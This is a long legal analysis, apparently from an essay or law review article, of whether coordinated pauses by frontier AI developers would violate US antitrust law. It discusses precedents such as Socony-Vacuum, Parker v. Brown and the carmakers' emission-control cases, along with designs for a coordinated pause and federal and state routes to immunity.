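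OpenAI's charter contains an intermediate case, a promise that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) treats this as a possible output restriction once another company accepts the help. That seems right, but the arrangement would be easier to defend than a bare pause because OpenAI would be putting its own people and resources into a joint effort.

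Developers could also defend the threshold as a standard. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy some products. Courts still apply the rule of reason because standards can make products safer and compatible, provided the process keeps interested companies from skewing the result. A threshold also restrains competition less than an agreed release date, because each developer can release its model as soon as it meets the threshold, and companies still compete to meet it first.

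The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge research joint ventures and bodies that develop standards under the rule of reason. But its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products, and Felstead concludes that development pauses may fall outside it.

Defendants' last argument is that a pause triggered by safety tests is too novel for the per se rule. No court has ruled on one, and the Court said in *NCAA* that it hesitates to apply the rule to arrangements that judges have little experience with. Plaintiffs have a good answer in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), where doctors who had agreed on maximum fees argued that judges knew too little about health care to condemn the agreement outright. The Court refused to justify the rule anew for each industry. Judges have long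 experience with competitors who agree to sell less, even if they know little about AI.

An agreement among developers that only sets release dates would probably fall under the per se rule, but a pause has a fair chance of escaping it if it is part of real joint work and an outsider triggers it under published criteria.

### Safety as a defense

Even under the rule of reason, a defendant must justify a restraint by its benefit to competition, and the Supreme Court has rejected several defenses based on public welfare. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It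 reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so a defendant may not ask a judge to decide otherwise for one trade.

AI developers should worry most about a later passage in that opinion. The Court observed that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, and that judges cannot protect the public by giving their makers monopoly privileges. It said exceptions for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

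*FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986) involved the same idea on a smaller scale. A group of dentists agreed to withhold patients' X-rays from insurers, who wanted to see them before paying for treatment. The dentists said that insurers who relied on X-rays alone would refuse treatment that patients needed. The Court did not apply the per se rule, but it still ruled against the dentists because they were in effect arguing that customers with more information would make dangerous choices. Developers who withhold a model because customers might misuse it are uncomfortably close to making the same argument.

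The Court was strictest in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). About a hundred lawyers whom Washington, D.C. paid to defend poor clients refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city agreed to do so within about two weeks. The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that better pay would mean better representation. It still applied the per se rule and held that these social justifications did not make the boycott any less unlawful.

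A developer that pauses gives up revenue, but it also saves the cost of training its next model and goes on selling the current one, and whoever is ahead stays ahead. This weakens the distinction developers can draw between themselves and the lawyers, who were raising their own pay.

The Supreme Court still follows these precedents. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a unanimous Court relied on *National Society of Professional Engineers* and *Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* when it refused special treatment for restraints said to serve "uniquely important social objectives beyond enhancing competition".

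### Harm to people outside the market

Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. In an ordinary market, a customer who worries about safety can pay more for a safer product, and a careless seller loses business. This does not protect bystanders, so competition could serve every customer well and still produce too little caution. If a model helps somebody make a pathogen, most of the victims will never have subscribed to it, and its subscribers will have had little reason to pay for the victims' safety.

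Harm to bystanders alone does not distinguish AI from engineering, though, because a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court knew that in 1978. The better distinction is that society can recover from a collapsed bridge. The victims sue, the licensing board acts and other engineers learn from the mistake. Nobody can rely on those corrections after a large enough catastrophe. The belief that competition works out well in the long run assumes there is time to correct errors.

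To accept the reply, a court would need evidence that the danger is real and that the pause reduces it. Evidence that developers elsewhere would not pause would count heavily against the companies. The companies would also have to show that no developer could achieve the same result by stopping alone, and that a shorter or narrower agreement would not be enough.

The court would then need a way to count the benefit. The most helpful precedent is *United States v. Brown University* (1993), which concerned an agreement among the Ivy League colleges and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to award financial aid only according to need. A federal appeals court told the trial judge to weigh MIT's argument that the agreement opened the colleges to poorer students. The appeals court, however, could describe that benefit as wider choice for the colleges' own customers. A developer could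 similarly argue that a disaster would destroy demand for all AI models, or that businesses will buy more AI once they trust it. Both claims are plausible, but neither is the real reason for the pause.

Finally, a judge would want to know where the exception stops, since makers of drugs and aircraft can also describe terrible accidents. The judge would also want to know why the companies had not gone to Congress. The developers' best answer is that the danger may arrive before a statute does, which would justify at most a short pause while Congress considers one. Few trial judges would want to be the first to accept this argument. Even if one did, that would be little comfort to a company's lawyers because, as Felstead points out, the company may spend years in litigation before it finds out.

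### The carmakers and the emission-control devices

The closest American precedent is a suit that the Justice Department brought on 10 January 1969, in the last days of the Johnson administration, against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. The department accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing equipment that reduces air pollution from cars. (The European Commission fined German carmakers over a comparable understanding about diesel emissions in 2021.)

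The week after the department sued, TIME reported in *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* that the federal government had encouraged the carmakers to work together on anti-pollution devices. The companies had licensed their patents on these devices to one another since 1955. But the department alleged that they used the arrangement to slow the work and hold down what they paid outside inventors.

The best-known example involved a part that feeds unburned gases from the crankcase back into the engine. General Motors had developed the part, which cost the buyer $5 to $10 and became standard on 1963 models. The department alleged that the companies could have installed it a year earlier but agreed not to. It also accused executives of lying when they called new exhaust controls "technologically impossible" for all 1966 models. The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler warned that the charges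 would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work the government wanted.

Fifteen states gave more detail in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), which asked the Supreme Court to hear a case of their own. They alleged that the companies had agreed to install pollution controls only on a uniform date they would set together. According to the states, the companies agreed in 1961 to hold back the crankcase device outside California until the 1963 model year, although some had been willing to install it sooner. In late 1962 and 1963, the companies allegedly agreed to delay an improved version that California's regulator was about to make mandatory. In 1972, the Court declined to hear the case itself.

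No court ever decided whether any of this happened. Before the suit, a grand jury investigated for eighteen months and returned no indictment. The Nixon administration then settled after eight months of negotiation. Judge Jesse Curtis, of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, recounted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969) that the companies would not sign any settlement that admitted liability. Los Angeles County, New York and others tried to join the case and block the settlement, because a judgment against the companies would have helped their own claims for treble damages. Curtis refused to let them join and approved the settlement as a consent decree in October 1969.

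The government's preferred line appears in the *Modified Final Judgment* that the same court entered in 1982. It barred the companies from agreeing to delay installing the devices or to "restrain individual decisions as to installation dates", but let them do otherwise lawful research together. A similar rule for AI would let developers study a dangerous capability jointly while each chose its own release date. The modified decree expired after five years. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1982), the Justice Department had tried to relax the original decree in 1981 without the public notice that the law requires, and Curtis set the change aside after a consumer group objected.

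The department's theory was that each company must decide for itself when to install new technology, and the states alleged a common date, which a coordinated release would also involve. Developers will say that the case points the other way, because the carmakers held back a device that protected the public and an AI pause would hold back something that endangers it. That is a fair point about motive and effect, but it does not answer the department's theory.

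The lawsuits that followed also make it harder for the developers to justify a delay by arguing that it protects bystanders. People who breathed the exhaust were not the carmakers' customers either, and their representatives sued under antitrust law. In 1973 the judge in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* objected to claims brought in the "guise of an antitrust violation" that had nothing to do with the purposes of the antitrust laws. The plaintiffs had conceded that they would not prove any specific delay. If harm to bystanders did not help those plaintiffs, a court may hesitate to accept protection of bystanders as a defense.

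### Four designs for a pause

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023), both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe how frontier developers might pause together. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training it. The other developers are told of the failure, stop work on similar models, restrict access to similar ones already in use and publish no related research. Everybody resumes once certain safety thresholds are met. The scheme has four versions, which differ in who holds developers to it.

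| Design | Who enforces it | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Nobody, apart from critics and whistleblowers | Each developer | Low |
| Formal agreement | The developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together | Very high |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Medium to high |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Very low, if the law is federal and binding |

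Under the public pressure approach, developers publish their test results, outsiders react, and each company decides whether to pause. Felstead sees little risk here because there is no agreement, and he is right about the basic version. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a developer might also announce in advance that it will pause if *any* frontier model proves dangerous. That is legally riskier, because if several rivals publish matching promises, each conditional on events at the others, a plaintiff will call them an offer and its acceptance. Alaga and Schuett advise developers to make such commitments independently and not to discuss them with one another.

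**Formal agreement.** The developers sign a contract to commission tests, report failures and pause, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. Felstead considers this a serious candidate for the per se rule, as a naked restriction on output. A defender could argue that a pause triggered by safety failures is not naked if the developers test and investigate together, but in Alaga and Schuett's scheme they mostly do not. The developer of the failed model investigates it, perhaps with an auditor, and Alaga and Schuett doubt that rivals could help, partly because of antitrust. Fear of antitrust liability therefore helps prevent the joint work that would make the pause easier to defend.

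Alaga and Schuett also propose a variation in which each developer contracts separately with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that would require its members to pause. This arrangement probably would not avoid the antitrust problem, although Alaga and Schuett, who note that they are not experts in the field, imagine that it would. The Court treated the engineers' code of ethics and the colleges' television plan, which were also rules of membership bodies, as agreements among the members.

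**Shared auditor.** Each developer signs its own contract with the same outside auditor, which tests every developer's models and tells the developers when to stop and when to resume. Alaga and Schuett favor this version and suggest that using an outsider may remove part of the antitrust problem. Felstead is more doubtful, because one company's failed test would still suppress another's output, but he thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would give the developers a colorable argument for the rule of reason.

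The two promises in each contract carry different risks. A developer's promise to stop when its own model fails is an ordinary arrangement with an inspector, and the risk is low. The promise to stop when a *rival's* model fails makes sense only if the rivals have promised the same. A developer that signs it knowing this is in much the same position as the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit*, who each knew that the others had received the same letter.

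Felstead holds that developers would not violate antitrust law by obeying a statute or regulation that required them to test and to pause. That is surely correct for a binding federal law, but it is too broad for state laws, since some restraints that states required have failed in court. In Alaga and Schuett's account of a legal requirement, the regulator responds to a failed test by "asking" the other developers to suspend similar work. If the statute did not oblige them to comply, this version would offer much less protection than a binding requirement.

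Under the private designs, the terms that make a pause more credible also make it more incriminating. In an essay that Felstead quotes, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's policy arm, wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". A plaintiff needs the same terms to prove a common scheme, and their absence is the main weakness in the present case against the developers. Companies that must notify one another of failures will leave a record of messages between rivals. If they check that the others have stopped, they show that each was relying on the rest. A company that agrees to pay a penalty for releasing a model has given up its freedom to release one.

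A vague pause is therefore safer in court, but labs may not keep to it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from technology, asked every lab in an open letter to stop its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to the labs' lack of confidence that the others would follow.

Under the rule of reason, the precise terms (a published trigger, an outside judge and a fixed end date) are evidence that the companies restrained no more than they had to. They also address Alaga and Schuett's concern that a leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold its competitors back. A court applying the per se rule would not consider any of that evidence, and the developers' lawyers would have to advise them before anyone knew which rule applied.

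## Encouragement and approval by federal officials

An NSA request to pause cryptography research will not by itself protect developers who comply from liability under Section 1. The Supreme Court rejected much the same defense from oil companies in 1940. Since then it has let federal regulation displace antitrust law only where Congress gave an agency power over the conduct and the agency used it. A few narrower rules help companies that carry out the government's own work, or that face criminal charges after relying on official advice.

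### The oil companies' buying program

In the early 1930s American oil companies were producing far more than they could sell. After prospectors found the huge East Texas field in 1930, the price of crude oil fell at one point to 10 or 15 cents a barrel. Many producers ignored state limits on output. Small refiners with nowhere to store their gasoline sold it for whatever they could get, and this "distress" gasoline lowered the price of everyone else's.

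Congress responded in June 1933 with the National Industrial Recovery Act. An industry could write a code of fair competition, and once the President approved it, conduct that complied with it was exempt from the antitrust laws. The oil industry had its code by August, with Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, in charge. He told an industry committee that "our task is to stabilize the oil industry upon a profitable basis".

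During 1934 Ickes approved four programs in which large companies bought distress gasoline from small refiners. The programs were short-lived, apparently because the Justice Department questioned their legality. That July his advisory board asked Charles Arnott, a vice-president of the oil company Socony-Vacuum, to lead a voluntary campaign against price wars among filling stations. Ickes then wrote a letter "requesting and authorizing" Arnott to form local committees that would "stabilize the price level". He added that the committees had to comply with the Act's clause against monopolistic practices.

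Arnott set up more than fifty committees, worked closely with the board and reported to it in December on a successful round of meetings in Chicago. He believed filling stations could not hold their prices while distress gasoline was flooding the wholesale market. At the next Chicago meeting, in January 1935, the companies began planning the program for which they were later prosecuted.

Each large company took on one or more small refiners, known as its "dancing partners", and bought their surplus at the going price. This kept the surplus off the spot market, where refiners sold gasoline for immediate delivery. Because the large companies' contracts with thousands of wholesalers followed the spot price, higher spot prices meant higher prices for wholesalers across ten midwestern states. The companies signed no contract to take part and faced no penalty for dropping out. They bought 757 tank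 cars of gasoline in the first month and kept buying for more than a year, well past the end of the Recovery Act in mid-1935.

A federal grand jury indicted the oil companies in December 1936. Roosevelt was still president and Ickes was still in his cabinet, but the Justice Department now asked a jury to convict the defendants for stabilizing prices. The jury found 16 companies and 30 individuals guilty. Twelve companies and five executives remained in the case when it reached the Supreme Court, which upheld their convictions in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940).

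The companies argued that officials had known of the program and gone along with it. The Court answered that Congress had provided one way to obtain an exemption, the President's approval under the Recovery Act, and the companies had not used it. If the silent approval of government employees were enough, volunteers rather than Congress would set national policy. It made no difference that the program served the Act's general aims. Even a properly approved program would have become unlawful if the companies had continued it after the Act expired.

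The Court also agreed that the trial judge could exclude evidence of official encouragement offered to show the program's purpose, because purpose did not matter under the per se rule. An AI developer could face the same ruling. If the rule of reason applied, a judge would probably let the jury hear about the NSA's request, because it helps explain why the companies stopped.

AI developers can point to two differences. First, Ickes had asked Arnott to deal with price wars at filling stations, and the companies extended the campaign to wholesale gasoline themselves, whereas the NSA apparently asked for the very pause that the developers adopted. That makes the developers' conduct look better, but the request doesn't supply the authority from Congress that the Court found missing. Second, the oil companies ignored a procedure that Congress had created, while nobody has identified one that the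 AI developers ignored. This difference hurts the developers more than it helps them, because if Congress has given no official the power to exempt a pause, the Sherman Act applies as it would to any other agreement.

### When federal regulation displaces antitrust law

Judges have developed an exception to antitrust law, called implied immunity, for companies under close federal regulation. It applies when a federal regulatory scheme cannot work alongside antitrust law, even though Congress never wrote an exemption. Because courts are deciding which of two statutes Congress meant to prevail, a company needs a statute to rely on, and a policy or presidential speech is not enough.

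In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities dealers, without giving the dealers a reason or a hearing. The Exchange argued that federal securities law left it to discipline its own market. That was generally true, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had no power to review how the Exchange applied its rules in a particular case. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Exchange had exceeded its authority to regulate itself by refusing the dealers a hearing, and that antitrust law gives way only as far as necessary for the securities law to work.

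In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the fixed commissions the Exchange's members charged investors were immune from antitrust challenge. The SEC had the power to change the rates, had studied them for years and was phasing them out. An antitrust court would have had to condemn them at once, whatever the SEC had decided, which would have made the SEC's power meaningless. A concurring opinion warned that an agency's reserve power to step in does not necessarily protect rules that the industry wrote itself.

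Companies that act voluntarily have had less success claiming antitrust immunity. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), an electric utility refused to sell or transmit power to towns that wanted to run their own systems. It argued that it was immune because a federal agency already regulated its industry. The Court replied that Congress had left these dealings mainly to the companies' business judgment, and that judges should hesitate to find immunity when regulators had not compelled the company's conduct.

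*National Gerimedical Hospital v. Blue Cross of Kansas City* (1981) is closer to the situation of an agency's request. Under a 1974 statute, local planning bodies tried to discourage unnecessary hospital building. Blue Cross, a health insurer, refused to contract with a new hospital that had not sought the local body's approval, and argued that it was supporting federal policy. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this defense because no regulator had required or approved the refusal, and the planning body had no power to compel it.

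AI developers' best argument comes from a footnote in that opinion, where the Court suggested that immunity might be necessary if a planning body had expressly urged hospitals to cooperate to save money. An agency that asks rivals to pause together has also urged cooperation. But the hospitals in the footnote would have been cooperating under a statute that created the planning bodies and set their goals. Developers would need to identify a statute that does the same for cryptography research.

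The most recent major decision is *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. Billing* (2007). Investors claimed that investment banks had jointly forced buyers of popular new shares to buy more later at rising prices, or to pay inflated commissions. The law firm Willkie, in *Supreme Court Addresses Implied Preclusion* (2007), sets out the four factors that led the Court to find immunity:

1. The conduct lies at the heart of what the regulation covers.
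2. The regulator has clear and adequate legal authority over it.
3. The regulator is actively using that authority.
4. Applying antitrust law as well would create a serious conflict.

The banks won because the line between lawful and unlawful ways of selling new shares was fine, and the Court thought that juries around the country would draw it in different places and scare banks away from lawful practices. SEC approval was not the reason, since the SEC had forbidden much of what the investors complained about. The Congressional Research Service notes in *"Clear Incompatibility" Between Antitrust and Securities Laws Implies Antitrust Immunity* that regulation alone does not put an industry beyond antitrust law.

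### The four factors and the requests of 2026

No court has applied these factors to Executive Order 14409 or to the cryptography request. The analysis below assumes in each case that the developers agreed with one another to do what officials wanted.

| Factor | Release review under the order | Cryptography request |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct at the heart of the regulation | Partly: the review covers a short delay for cyber testing, but not a general slowdown | Doubtful: no known statute regulates private code-breaking research as such |
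| Clear legal authority | No | None that the government has named |
| Active use of that authority | Officials review models, but there is no sign that they review agreements between developers | The NSA is asking for restraint and drafting rules |
| Serious conflict with antitrust law | Weak | Weak, except for the problem of secrecy |

Both cases are weakest on the question of official authority. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form", and section 3 of the order disclaims any mandatory clearance requirement. The Federal Register text also requires agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", which includes the Sherman Act. In any case, a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order.

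The NSA's authority is no clearer. Existing law lets the government control exports of encryption technology and keep some patent applications secret, but neither power obviously extends to stopping research inside an American company. Reuters, in a report The Jerusalem Post carried as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* (2026), noted that officials have rarely used security clearances to restrict theoretical science. It compared the draft rules to the encryption controls the government tried and failed to impose in the 1990s.

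Developers would also struggle to show a serious conflict, because Section 1 does not stop any of them from doing what the government asked. Each can submit its model for testing or stop its own research without promising its rivals anything. In *Gordon*, by contrast, stockbrokers could not have charged the common rates that the SEC allowed while obeying an antitrust court that banned those rates.

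The developers' best reply is that a trial would itself do damage. Jurors would have to separate lawful talks with the NSA from unlawful promises between companies, largely on classified evidence, and companies that feared a mistaken verdict might stop reporting dangerous discoveries. The Court took a similar concern seriously in *Credit Suisse*, but there it was protecting the work of an agency to which Congress had given authority over the whole subject. Courts can also protect secrets more narrowly. The government can ask a judge to exclude evidence that would harm national security, which sometimes ends the case. Only the government can invoke that privilege, so a developer cannot count on it if a later administration does not want to help.

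The model rejections that VandeHei reported might count as active use of authority, but officials would still need a statute authorizing them. Export controls come closest to supporting immunity because Congress has authorized them and companies must obey them. Even then, immunity would cover only the restriction officials imposed, not a wider slowdown that developers arranged themselves.

### Companies that act for the government

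The Sherman Act does not apply to the government's own conduct, as the Postal Service decision of 2004 confirmed, but private companies that work with an agency do not automatically share that protection. The utility in *Otter Tail* relied on contracts with a federal bureau that limited its duty to transmit power. The Court said that government contracting officers cannot grant immunity from the Sherman Act.

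A contractor has a better case when the government required its conduct. In the 1990s, Network Solutions managed the master list of internet domains under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. Name.Space, a competitor, sued when Network Solutions refused to add new endings alongside ".com". In *Name.Space v. Network Solutions* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled for Network Solutions because its agreement and government policy had compelled the refusal. The court declined to hold that federal contractors are immune in general.

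Under the broader rule of *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a contractor that does what the government directed is not liable for the result if Congress validly authorized the work. The Supreme Court held in *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016) that a contractor loses this protection if it breaks federal law and the government's explicit instructions.

An AI developer's defense depends largely on whether the government hired it to do the research it stopped. If the NSA had hired three companies to search for weaknesses in ciphers and then told each to halt that work, each would have a strong defense. As far as anyone has reported, the NSA instead asked the developers to pause their own research. A developer that holds unrelated government contracts is not acting as a contractor when it changes its own research plans.

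An NSA request may give a company little legal protection, as telephone companies learned in a case about privacy rather than antitrust. In *Hepting v. AT&T*, filed in 2006, customers alleged that AT&T had helped the agency monitor communications without warrants. The federal court for the Northern District of California, where *Buist v. Anthropic* is now pending, refused to dismiss the suit even though the government invoked the state secrets privilege. A 2008 statute then protected AT&T by requiring courts to dismiss such cases if the Attorney General certified, among other things, that the company had received a written request stating that the President had authorized the program and that officials had found it lawful.

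### Official assurances and criminal charges

A person facing prison for doing what an official said was legal may have a defense called entrapment by estoppel. The Supreme Court extended this kind of protection to a company in *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973). The government had prosecuted the company for discharging waste into a river. The company said it had relied on Army Corps of Engineers regulations, which had long treated the statute as covering only waste that obstructed shipping. The Court held that the company should have had a chance to prove that reliance.

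Federal courts in California ask a defendant to show the following:

- an official with authority to give advice on the point told the defendant that the conduct was lawful;
- the official knew the relevant facts;
- the defendant relied on the advice, and it was reasonable to do so.

An NSA official's request for a pause will usually fail the first of these. The agency does not enforce or interpret the antitrust laws, and a request to stop research does not address whether rivals may agree to stop together. Even Ickes, whose letter used the word "authorizing", had told Arnott to stay within a clause against monopolistic practices. A developer that wants an assurance it can use should seek it from the Justice Department, which can state its views in a business review letter, and should describe the whole arrangement, including what the companies have said to one another.

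The defense also does not bar a suit for treble damages. Subscribers made no promise to the developer, and a federal official's mistaken advice does not take away their claim.

### One pause, taken through three stages

If three developers promise one another to stop their cryptography research for six months, their protection from antitrust liability could vary widely with what federal officials do about it.

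When the NSA asks for the pause, the companies' promises in response create a horizontal agreement that would not otherwise exist. Under *Socony-Vacuum*, the companies cannot treat the NSA's request as permission.

An official might review the terms of a pause, shorten it to three months and approve it. The protection this gives the companies depends mainly on whether a statute lets that official authorize an agreement between competitors. If there is no such statute, the companies are hardly better off than if the official had only requested the pause, though an assurance from the Justice Department could help in a criminal case. If a statute does give that power, the approval protects the three-month pause for as long as both the statute and the approval last. A fourth month would be the companies' own agreement, as the oil companies' program was after mid-1935.

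If an agency with authority from Congress orders each company separately to stop the research, each can obey without any promise from the others, and obeying breaks no antitrust law. Promises among the companies would still be risky if they covered more than the order did, for instance by adding a topic or delaying the restart until all three companies were ready. If the order requires the companies to act together, say by restarting on a common date, they have a strong claim to immunity for that joint step, because they could not obey both the order and Section 1. They would still have to show that Congress gave the agency the power to require it.

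## Immunity for restraints adopted by a US state

Unlike an NSA official, a state legislature can let competitors restrain trade together without an act of Congress. This protection, called state-action immunity, comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), which concerned raisin sales. It covers a restraint that a state has adopted as its own policy and, where private companies carry it out, supervises.

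### The raisin program

In 1940, one district of California grew almost all the raisins that Americans ate and nearly half the world's crop. Under a 1933 state law, ten growers there could petition a commission for a plan to limit what growers sold. The commission consisted of the state's director of agriculture and eight people whom the governor had appointed. It held a public hearing, and a committee drafted the terms, which the commission could change. The director picked most of the committee from growers' nominees. If 65 percent of the growers, owning 51 percent of the acreage, consented, the plan bound everyone, and selling outside it was a crime.

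The 1940 plan let each grower sell only 30 percent of his standard raisins freely. Half the crop went into a pool that the committee sold off slowly, at no less than the market price. At least 20 percent went to by-products and similar uses. Growers expected $45 a ton before the plan took effect, and immediately afterward the price was $55 or more. Brown, a grower and packer who had already promised raisins to customers, sued.

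The Court assumed that the program would have violated the Sherman Act if the growers had created it by agreement, but upheld it because the restraint rested on the legislature's command. The states are sovereign under the Constitution except where Congress has limited them, so a judge should not assume that Congress meant to override a state's control of its own officials unless Congress said so. The Sherman Act applies to "persons", including corporations, and never mentions states, so the Court concluded that it forbids individual action and not state action. But the Court added that a state cannot protect violators simply by "authorizing them to violate it, or by declaring that their action is lawful".

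This reasoning does not help a company that acts on a federal agency's request. A state has its own lawmaking power, which Congress usually leaves alone, while an agency has only the powers that Congress gave it.

Federal officials were deeply involved in *Parker*, but the immunity rested on California's command. The Department of Agriculture helped draft the raisin program, and a federal corporation lent more than $5 million on condition that California adopt it. The Court relied on those facts to show that the program did not conflict with federal farm policy. The federal government's lawyers told the Court that the program violated the Sherman Act. If the NSA's request were the only official act behind a pause, *Parker* would not apply, and a governor's endorsement would not change that.

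### The two parts of the *Midcal* test

California also had a law on wine prices. Producers and wholesalers filed prices with the state, the price that one wholesaler filed bound every other wholesaler of that brand in the area, and anyone who sold for less could lose a licence. The state charged Midcal Aluminum, a distributor, with selling 27 cases of Gallo wine too cheaply. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Court held that the scheme was not immune and set out the test that courts still use:

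1. The state must have clearly expressed the restraint as its policy.
2. The state must actively supervise the policy.

The wine law passed the first part because it plainly allowed producers to fix resale prices. It failed the second because the state enforced prices that it had neither set nor reviewed. The Court called this a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price-fixing.

Two earlier cases show how a company can fail on the first part. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), a couple buying a house could not find a lawyer who would examine the title for less than the local bar's minimum fee. The state bar, which was a state agency for some purposes, was prepared to discipline lawyers who charged less. The Court found no immunity because the state's highest court, which regulated lawyers, had never required the fees. In *Cantor v. Detroit Edison* (1976), an electric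 company gave its customers light bulbs at no separate charge, and a shopkeeper who sold bulbs sued. A state commission had approved the practice as part of the company's tariff, and the company needed its permission to stop. But a majority found no immunity because Michigan had no policy on light bulbs and the commission had merely accepted what the company filed.

*Goldfarb* suggested that a state must compel the restraint. *Southern Motor Carriers Rate Conference v. United States* (1985) relaxed that requirement for private companies. Four southeastern states allowed, but did not require, trucking companies to jointly propose freight rates to state commissions. The Court held that permission was enough if the state clearly meant to replace competition with regulation. This decision makes immunity conceivable for a voluntary scheme among AI developers.

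A general grant of power does not amount to permission to restrain competition, however. In *FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System* (2013), a public hospital authority in Georgia bought the only rival hospital in its county. State law let such authorities acquire hospitals, but the Court unanimously held that this did not show a policy of letting them create monopolies. Many public bodies and companies have the power to buy things, and they normally have to follow the antitrust laws when they use it.

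The second part is harder to satisfy because it depends on what officials actually do. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), an Oregon surgeon turned down a partnership in the local clinic and opened a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic took part in reviews of his competence that threatened his right to treat patients at the local hospital. Oregon required hospitals to hold such reviews, but no state official could overturn an unfair one, so the doctors had no immunity.

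*FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992) concerned fees that state officials had the power to reject but barely reviewed. Title insurers, which protect buyers of land against flaws in the seller's ownership, agreed on fees for title searches through private rating bureaus. They filed the fees with state insurance offices, and the fees took effect unless the state objected in time. In Wisconsin and Montana, officials checked most filings only for arithmetic errors and ignored some altogether. Wisconsin received information about one filing seven years late, and the rates stayed in force throughout. The Court held that the possibility of state supervision cannot replace an actual decision by the state.

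A regulator can also be too close to the industry. North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practicing dentists. After dentists complained about cheap teeth-whitening, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop, and they did. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Court held that a board whose controlling members compete in the market they regulate needs supervision like any private group, whatever the state calls it. The Court also listed the few things that supervision always requires:

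- the supervisor reviews the substance of the decision, and not only the procedure;
- the supervisor can veto or change it;
- the supervisor actually decides;
- the supervisor does not compete in the market.

### The four carmakers and California

In 2019 the Justice Department investigated whether Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen had conspired by making a voluntary deal with California on car emissions. Federal agencies were then writing a rule to end the state's power to set stricter limits than the federal government's. The deal, reached in July, was a compromise that was stricter than the proposed federal rule and looser than California's existing one. The California Air Resources Board's *California and major automakers reach groundbreaking framework agreement on clean emission standards* called the four companies "a consortium of automakers" that had agreed on a voluntary framework.

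The fullest account of what followed is the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Preliminary Review of Allegations Concerning the Antitrust Division's Handling of the Automakers* (2024). Notes from a 30 July meeting recorded the concern that the companies "would voluntarily restrict output" to meet a California target. A week later, career lawyers in the Antitrust Division wrote in a draft that the deal might have gone "too far" to be a legitimate standard, and that state-action immunity probably would not apply. They later added that no precedent was directly on point, and that a judge might allow the deal because of its "laudable goal".

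President Trump criticized the carmakers on Twitter on 21 August. The next afternoon, a senior official gave the draft's supervising author less than two hours to turn it into a memorandum opening an investigation. The final memorandum treated state action as the closest question and left it for more research. In *Testimony of John W. Elias* (Elias, 2020), a division lawyer who had reported the case as a whistleblower told a House committee that the staff had not yet established whether California law authorized the deal. The enforcement lawyers who took over the case doubted that it had a sound basis.

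The carmakers told the division that each had dealt with California separately. One said that state regulators had offered it non-negotiable terms to settle future claims that it had missed the state's stricter standards. The division then asked each company whether it had agreed with the others, and all four swore that they had not. Makan Delrahim, who led the division, later said that "their stories did not match", but the division closed the case in January 2020. The companies learned of the closure on 7 February (Shepardson, 2020, *U.S. ends antitrust probe of four automakers over California emissions deal*).

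Four years later the Inspector General found too little evidence of improper political influence to expand the review. The report did describe troubling emails from an official in another division, who wanted the investigation to move faster and complained that supporters of the deal wanted to "stick a finger in the eye of the President".

In a letter to Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) explained that it had suspected the four carmakers of agreeing with one another because they had signed the terms in a single block, under the words "we all agree". The department wrote that if they had agreed, California's part in the deal would not have been a defense by itself, citing *Socony-Vacuum*, the oil companies' case. It said the carmakers would have needed either state-action immunity or the separate protection for petitioning government.

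The carmakers avoided liability because investigators found no agreement, so the case is no precedent for immunity. They would have struggled to meet the first part of the *Midcal* test, since a voluntary framework is not a regulation and nobody had identified a California law that let carmakers jointly limit what they sold. The second part might have been easier to meet, because state regulators proposed the terms.

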